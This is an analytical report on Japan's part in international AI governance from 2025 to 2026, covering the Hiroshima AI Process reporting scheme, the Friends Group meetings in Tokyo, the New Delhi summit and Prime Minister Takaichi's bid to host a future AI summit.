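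Three of the leading American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had reported, which matters more than how many organisations reported in total. Meta had not reported, and neither had any organisation from Britain, France or Italy, although their governments had helped to create the scheme.

Companies choose whether to report, and they describe their own conduct, which leaves the scheme open to an obvious objection. Teramura and Iida explain how the OECD publishes the answers but mention no audit of them. A company could overstate its testing or decline to take part without any penalty under the scheme.

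Supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process see its voluntary character as an advantage. Harayama said at the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting that voluntary involvement without legal obligations set the group apart from other international frameworks, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). The same reasoning also applies to the reports, since companies are more willing to join a scheme that cannot punish them. Publication still puts some pressure on companies, because customers and researchers can compare their answers and sometimes check them against the companies' products.

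That defence works better for watermarks than for safety testing. Anyone with the right tools can check whether a company's images carry a watermark, but outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly it tested a model before release, which matters more for dangerous abilities.

At a meeting in Paris in November 2025, OECD staff proposed simpler answer options, links to a catalogue of tools for managing AI risks, and separate versions for developers and users of AI. According to MIC, Teramura asked for easier-to-read reports and more consideration for small companies. These ideas would probably attract more participants, but none involved checking the answers.

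### The Friends Group meets in Tokyo

On 27 and 28 February 2025, just over two weeks after the Paris summit, Japan hosted the Friends Group's first in-person meeting at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo. The group had grown from 49 countries and regions at its launch to 55. About 40 of them, including the whole G7, sent representatives, mostly at director-general level. Iida chaired the meeting. MIC aimed to work more closely with countries beyond the G7, train officials from developing countries in AI policy, and get more developers to use the Reporting Framework.

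Ishiba opened the meeting with a video message. He thanked the participating countries and stressed the importance of international cooperation in promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", according to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. Four other politicians took part:

| Name | Office | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Kiuchi Minoru | Minister of State for Science and Technology Policy | Speech at the reception |
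| Taira Masaaki | Minister for Digital Transformation | Video message |
| Adachi Masashi | State Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications | Speech at the reception |
| Ikuina Akiko | Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs | Closing remarks |

Adachi said he wanted the countries to advance international rule-making by building a shared understanding of their problems. Ikuina said the Process was moving from forming global governance to implementing it, according to the foreign ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs IKUINA Akiko attended the closing ceremony* (2025). She also promised that Japan would support developing countries that wanted to establish their own AI governance.

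Japan used two cabinet ministers and a prime minister's message for a meeting of foreign officials, while the most senior politician MIC names in Paris, where presidents and prime ministers gathered, was a Parliamentary Vice-Minister. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in priority, because a minister can give a speech at a Tokyo hotel in an evening, while foreign travel is difficult in February, when parliament debates the budget. Ishiba and Taira also did not attend the Tokyo meeting in person. But a video message to Paris would have taken Ishiba no more time than the one he recorded for Tokyo, so Japan evidently put more political effort into the meeting about its own project.

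The meeting's main new result was the Partners Community, which supports the Friends Group and encourages developers to use the Reporting Framework. It had 16 founding members:

- **Japanese companies:** Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank
- **American companies:** Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce
- **Public bodies:** the OECD, the World Bank and the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), which runs Japan's foreign aid
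- **Non-profit organisation:** SaferAI, a French group that works on managing AI risks

Membership is free and carries no duties. Members can attend Friends Group meetings and give information to member governments. The seven Japanese founders were also the seven Japanese companies that published reports in April, and all five American founders had reported by November. The Community therefore began mostly with companies that were ready to use the Framework anyway. By November it had 30 members, including Anthropic, Adobe and the United Nations Development Programme.

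Japan also asked Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, to keep promoting the Process, especially the Reporting Framework and the growth of the Friends Group. In their statement on AI at Kananaskis in June, the G7 leaders mentioned the Process as a means to other goals. They planned to use it as a source of tools for building trust between businesses and consumers as smaller companies adopt AI, and listed the Friends Group among several initiatives for working with developing countries. By November the group had 59 members.

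## 2026: the New Delhi summit and Japan's bid to host

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Modi presided, and the guests included Macron, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. India had invited Japan's prime minister in August 2025, when Ishiba held the office. Takaichi, who replaced him that October, sent a video message to the leaders' session on 19 February. Neither her office nor the foreign ministry gives a reason for her absence.

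### Takaichi's message

Takaichi (2026) began *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* by backing India's aim of using AI for inclusive growth and the protection of the planet. She argued that AI could drive economic and social development only if countries shared a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystem that minimized the risks, and that the key to this was "trustworthiness".

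She used that word or "trustworthy" eight times and never defined either. Near the end she spoke of AI that "reflects our value of trustworthiness", which sounds more like a selling point for Japanese products than a property anyone could test. The Hiroshima texts have used the word since 2023, but they accompany it with a list of things developers should do.

Takaichi then said that Japan had started the Hiroshima AI Process and led the work on the first international norms for generative AI. Its Friends Group now had 60 countries and regions, including members from the Global South. She announced that "a leading AI company from India" had become a partner and that Japan would hold a ministerial meeting of the group in Tokyo the next month.

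Neither she nor the Japanese text named the company. The most likely candidate is Infosys, an IT services firm that describes itself as the first Indian organisation to take part in the Reporting Framework. This is a guess, because reporting and joining the Partners Community are separate steps.

The longest part of the message was about working with India, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Japan would help build AI that reflects each country's languages and culture, train specialists, promote joint research, develop uses of AI for local problems and ensure AI is safe. Kishida had spoken mainly about rules and guidelines at the Seoul summit. Takaichi added an offer of practical help to poorer countries, which suited a summit in India.

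She closed with Japan's plans. She called AI "the pillar of my Japan Growth Strategy" and said the government would promote public and private investment in it. Finally, she said Japan intended to host a summit "at the earliest opportunity" and asked for support.

Takaichi said little about the risks of AI. The only ones she specified were "those related to information security", and safety came last in her list of areas for cooperation. She did not mention weapons, loss of control, or disinformation, which Kishida had raised in Seoul. She also did not name J-AISI, although Kishida had presented it in Seoul and she was trying to expand it.

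### Who went to New Delhi

Uno Yoshimasa, Special Advisor to the Prime Minister, represented Japan in person, according to the foreign ministry's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A special advisor works directly for the prime minister, outside the ministries. The foreign ministry reports no remarks by him.

Officials in Tokyo knew that Japan's delegations had been junior. Shortly before the summit, the Cabinet Office compared who had represented the G7 countries, the EU, India, South Korea and China in person at the first three summits. The comparison appears in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of slides on J-AISI and the bid to host. Japan was the only one of the eleven that had never sent a leader or a full minister, and Uno's trip did not change that. Even China, which had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley, sent a vice-premier to Paris.

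According to the same slides, Ishiba sent no message to the Paris summit because France accepted only attendance in person. He could not have sent a video like the one he recorded for the Friends Group two weeks later, so his silence in Paris is weak evidence of his priorities.

Harayama, of the Global Partnership on AI's Tokyo centre, also went, with three of her staff, two academics and a master's student. The centre describes their week in *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 16 February the centre and its sister centres in Paris and Montreal ran a side event on young people and AI governance, where the Tokyo team presented a project in which students investigate how organisations use AI in practice. On 20 February Harayama told the Partnership's council about a study of AI agents, for which her team was still choosing companies and deciding what to ask them.

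### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

Japan did more to prepare the summit than its delegation suggests. India divided the agenda into seven themes, including skills, science, resilience and fair access to computing resources. Japan co-chaired the working group on another, safe and trusted AI.

The group wrote a Guidance Note on AI Governance. Modi and Takaichi endorsed the Note's principles in a joint statement on AI in early July, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They did not list the principles, but in the same passage they said governance should be "risk-balanced, participatory, informed, proportionate, interoperable, and adaptive", and some of this may come from the Note. Those adjectives would fit Japan's preference for voluntary rules, since none of them requires a law or a penalty.

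The summit also produced the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help governments that cannot afford to develop their own tests, if institutes contribute to it and keep the material up to date. So far Modi and Takaichi have only "encouraged relevant institutions to explore cooperation" through it. J-AISI, which has testing guides and an open-source evaluation tool, would be an obvious contributor.

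The joint statement says that "Japan" co-chaired the group but names no ministry or institute, so it is unclear who did the work on the Japanese side. It could have been MIC, which leads on the Hiroshima AI Process, J-AISI, which has the technical staff, or both.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Japan endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out on 21 February, the day after the summit closed. By 25 February, 91 countries, regions and international organisations had endorsed it, according to the foreign ministry's Japanese summary. They included the whole G7, China, Russia, South Korea and Brazil. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this declaration, so Japan did not have to choose between its G7 partners this time.

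The signatories agreed to cooperate on seven subjects:

- cheaper and wider access to AI resources
- the spread of successful uses of AI from one region to another
- safe and trusted AI, as a basis for social and economic benefits
- AI in science, through shared research infrastructure
- AI that helps more people take part in society and the economy
- training and education
- resilient and energy-efficient AI systems

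The Declaration promotes voluntary, non-binding guidelines and principles, so it requires no more of Japan than the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts did. Safety, which was the reason for meeting at Bletchley, is now one subject among seven, and the signatories value it as a means to economic and social benefits.

The foreign ministry does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in its summary. The summary was for a Japanese audience and the Process is Japan's main achievement in this field, so the ministry would probably have mentioned it if the Declaration had given it any notable support. Modi reaffirmed the importance of the Process in the July statement, but that statement was bilateral.

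### The Friends Group meets again in Tokyo

Japan had more control over the agenda at home. On 15 and 16 March 2026 the Friends Group held its second in-person meeting, again at the Hotel New Otani, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. The group had grown to 66 countries and regions, six more than Takaichi had cited in February. The Partners Community had 38 members, up from 26 in October 2025, when MIC published its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025).

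Five Japanese politicians took part, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026):

| Name | Office | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hayashi Yoshimasa | Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications | Speeches at the opening and the reception |
| Onoda Kimi | Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Speech at the reception |
| Horiuchi Noriko | State Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications | Read out Takaichi's message |
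| Mukoyama Jun | Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications | Opening remarks; announced the Action Plan |
| Shimada Tomoaki | Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs | Closing remarks |

The Japanese government had promised a ministerial meeting, and nine countries were represented at that level: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. This was a higher rank than in 2025, when most countries sent directors-general, but none of the eight foreign countries belongs to the G7, where the Process began. Turnout also fell, from about 40 members in 2025 to 34, counting Japan, even though the group had grown. About half of the Friends Group did not attend, so countries evidently find it easy to join but do not all consider the meeting worth the trip.

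#### Takaichi's memory of 2016

Takaichi did not attend, but Horiuchi read out her message, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), which repeated much of what she had told the New Delhi summit. Takaichi also recalled that, as communications minister at Takamatsu in 2016, she had "great expectations for the potential of AI" and believed that it would transform the world's economy and society. She had therefore called for discussion of its effects and of principles for developing it.

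The two official versions differ on the result of her proposal. In the English translation it led to "AI R&D Guidelines", while in the Japanese original it led to "AI development principles". In both, she presented the Hiroshima AI Process as continuing something she had begun seven years earlier. That is fair as regards the idea, but the 2023 Process was Kishida's initiative, prompted in large part by ChatGPT.

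Takaichi did not mention her wish to host a summit, although many of the governments she had just asked for support were in the audience.

#### The Action Plan

The meeting's main product was the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026, a list of things that members and partners would do voluntarily over the following year. MIC set out who would do what in *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*:

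| Action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Reporting Framework | OECD, MIC, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and a website on governance and transparency | MIC, Egypt's communications ministry, Singapore's media and communications regulator, and 15 partners, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SaferAI |
| A study of how the Reporting Framework fits with national systems | MIC, the Singaporean regulator, Fayston Preparatory School |
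| A website on good uses of AI for social problems | MIC and 11 other bodies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Courses at an "AI Academy" | World Bank, MIC |
| Training in the Global South and elsewhere | JICA, Microsoft, the Asian Productivity Organization, the Global Partnership on AI |

This is progress from what Kishida announced in 2024, because each action is now assigned to someone. The actions are modest: workshops, websites, courses and one study. Apart from Japan, only three of the 66 members' governments (Egypt, Singapore and Thailand) took one on. The plan doesn't include testing models or checking what companies say in their reports.

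The training may matter most to the newer members. A ministry in Laos or Peru is unlikely to regulate a frontier developer, but it will have to decide which AI systems to buy and how to use them, and it needs people who can judge them. The World Bank announced the academy at the meeting. The OECD launched a pilot version of a revised Reporting Framework.

### The bid to host

Before her announcement in New Delhi, Takaichi had told ministries on 19 December 2025 to work towards holding a summit in Japan as early as possible. She gave the order in Tokyo, at a meeting of the government's AI strategy headquarters. According to Jiji Press in *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, she said that "AI will dictate our national power" and that it was time to "launch a counteroffensive" with the private sector. On the same day, a subcommittee of her Liberal Democratic Party had asked the government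 to consider hosting a summit early.

The Cabinet Office gave the reasons in its slides. It argued that AI now determines how powerful countries are, and that the United States and China are fighting for supremacy in it. Chairing a summit would let Japan show leadership, spread the Hiroshima AI Process and gain influence over the debate on trustworthy AI. Hosting would also attract foreign companies, talent and money, especially in fields where officials think Japan can win, such as "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, and it would get the Japanese public more interested in using AI.

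These reasons are mostly commercial and diplomatic. Japan had yet to settle the agenda, along with the budget, city, date and guest list. It had therefore decided to hold a summit before deciding what the summit should achieve. This is a normal way to plan, and a host can add substance later.

#### When it could happen

The Cabinet Office was aiming for 2028 or later as "the earliest opportunity", because Switzerland had already announced that it would host in 2027. The office had also heard that other countries were considering bids, and it planned to use the New Delhi summit to find out which ones.

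Japan has another reason to want the chair. Its next G7 presidency is due in 2030, on the usual seven-year rotation. Hosting an AI summit in 2028 or 2029 would let it set the agenda sooner, for a much larger group that might include China.

#### Support from earlier hosts

The summits have no permanent secretariat to choose a host, so a bidder mainly needs other governments to agree. Takaichi has gained the support of two leaders who have hosted a summit. On 1 April 2026 she and Macron issued a joint statement on AI, the *Déclaration conjointe franco-japonaise sur la coopération dans le domaine de l’intelligence artificielle*, in which he welcomed and supported Japan's wish to host one as soon as possible. They also called for more joint safety research through their countries' AI safety institutes.

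She raised the subject again on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France, at a lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies. According to the foreign ministry's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), she said Japan would work with other countries and technology companies with a view to hosting. Two days later in Paris, French and Japanese officials discussed working together towards a summit in Japan, as the ministry reported in *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026).

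Modi added his support in the joint statement of early July. It refers to Takaichi's "announcement that Japan will host the AI Summit", which is firmer than anything she had said herself. This looks like loose drafting, since Japanese officials still said only that Japan wished to host. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance that month, Onishi, a Parliamentary Vice-Minister, said that about 70 countries and regions now supported the Hiroshima AI Process and that Japan would like to host a summit early.

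#### A different tone on risk

During 2026 Takaichi began to speak more directly about the dangers of AI. In February she mentioned only information security. At Evian she referred to "serious risks posed by frontier AI" and to the cybersecurity of finance, telecommunications and electricity. In their July statement, she and Modi said that the most capable models could help both attackers and defenders, and that "responsible partners" had a legitimate need for such models in cyber defence. Neither country makes the leading models, so both have an interest in who gets access to them.

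Takaichi went furthest on 9 November, when she spoke online to a French-hosted meeting on AI security. She said advanced AI was creating new security problems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, that countries had to deal with together (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026). Loss of control had been a central worry at Bletchley three years earlier, but no published account of what Japan's prime ministers told the four summits mentions it.

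She did not sign the meeting's closing document, Ziegler reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026). This was apparently the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency published that day. Ziegler's headline says she rejected international rules, which is an overstatement because the text set no deadlines or common risk limits. Only six countries signed, and the United States and China were not among them, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Still, Japan wants to host the next available summit and has promoted a voluntary code for three years, so it might have been expected to sign a voluntary call for safety from its main European supporter.

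At the same meeting Takaichi repeated that Japan aimed to host a summit at an early date. She linked this aim to progress under an "evolved" version of the Free and Open Indo-Pacific, the Japanese foreign policy that many governments, including China's, see as a response to Chinese power. That could make it harder to persuade China to take part. As of her November remarks, Japan had not announced a year or a city.
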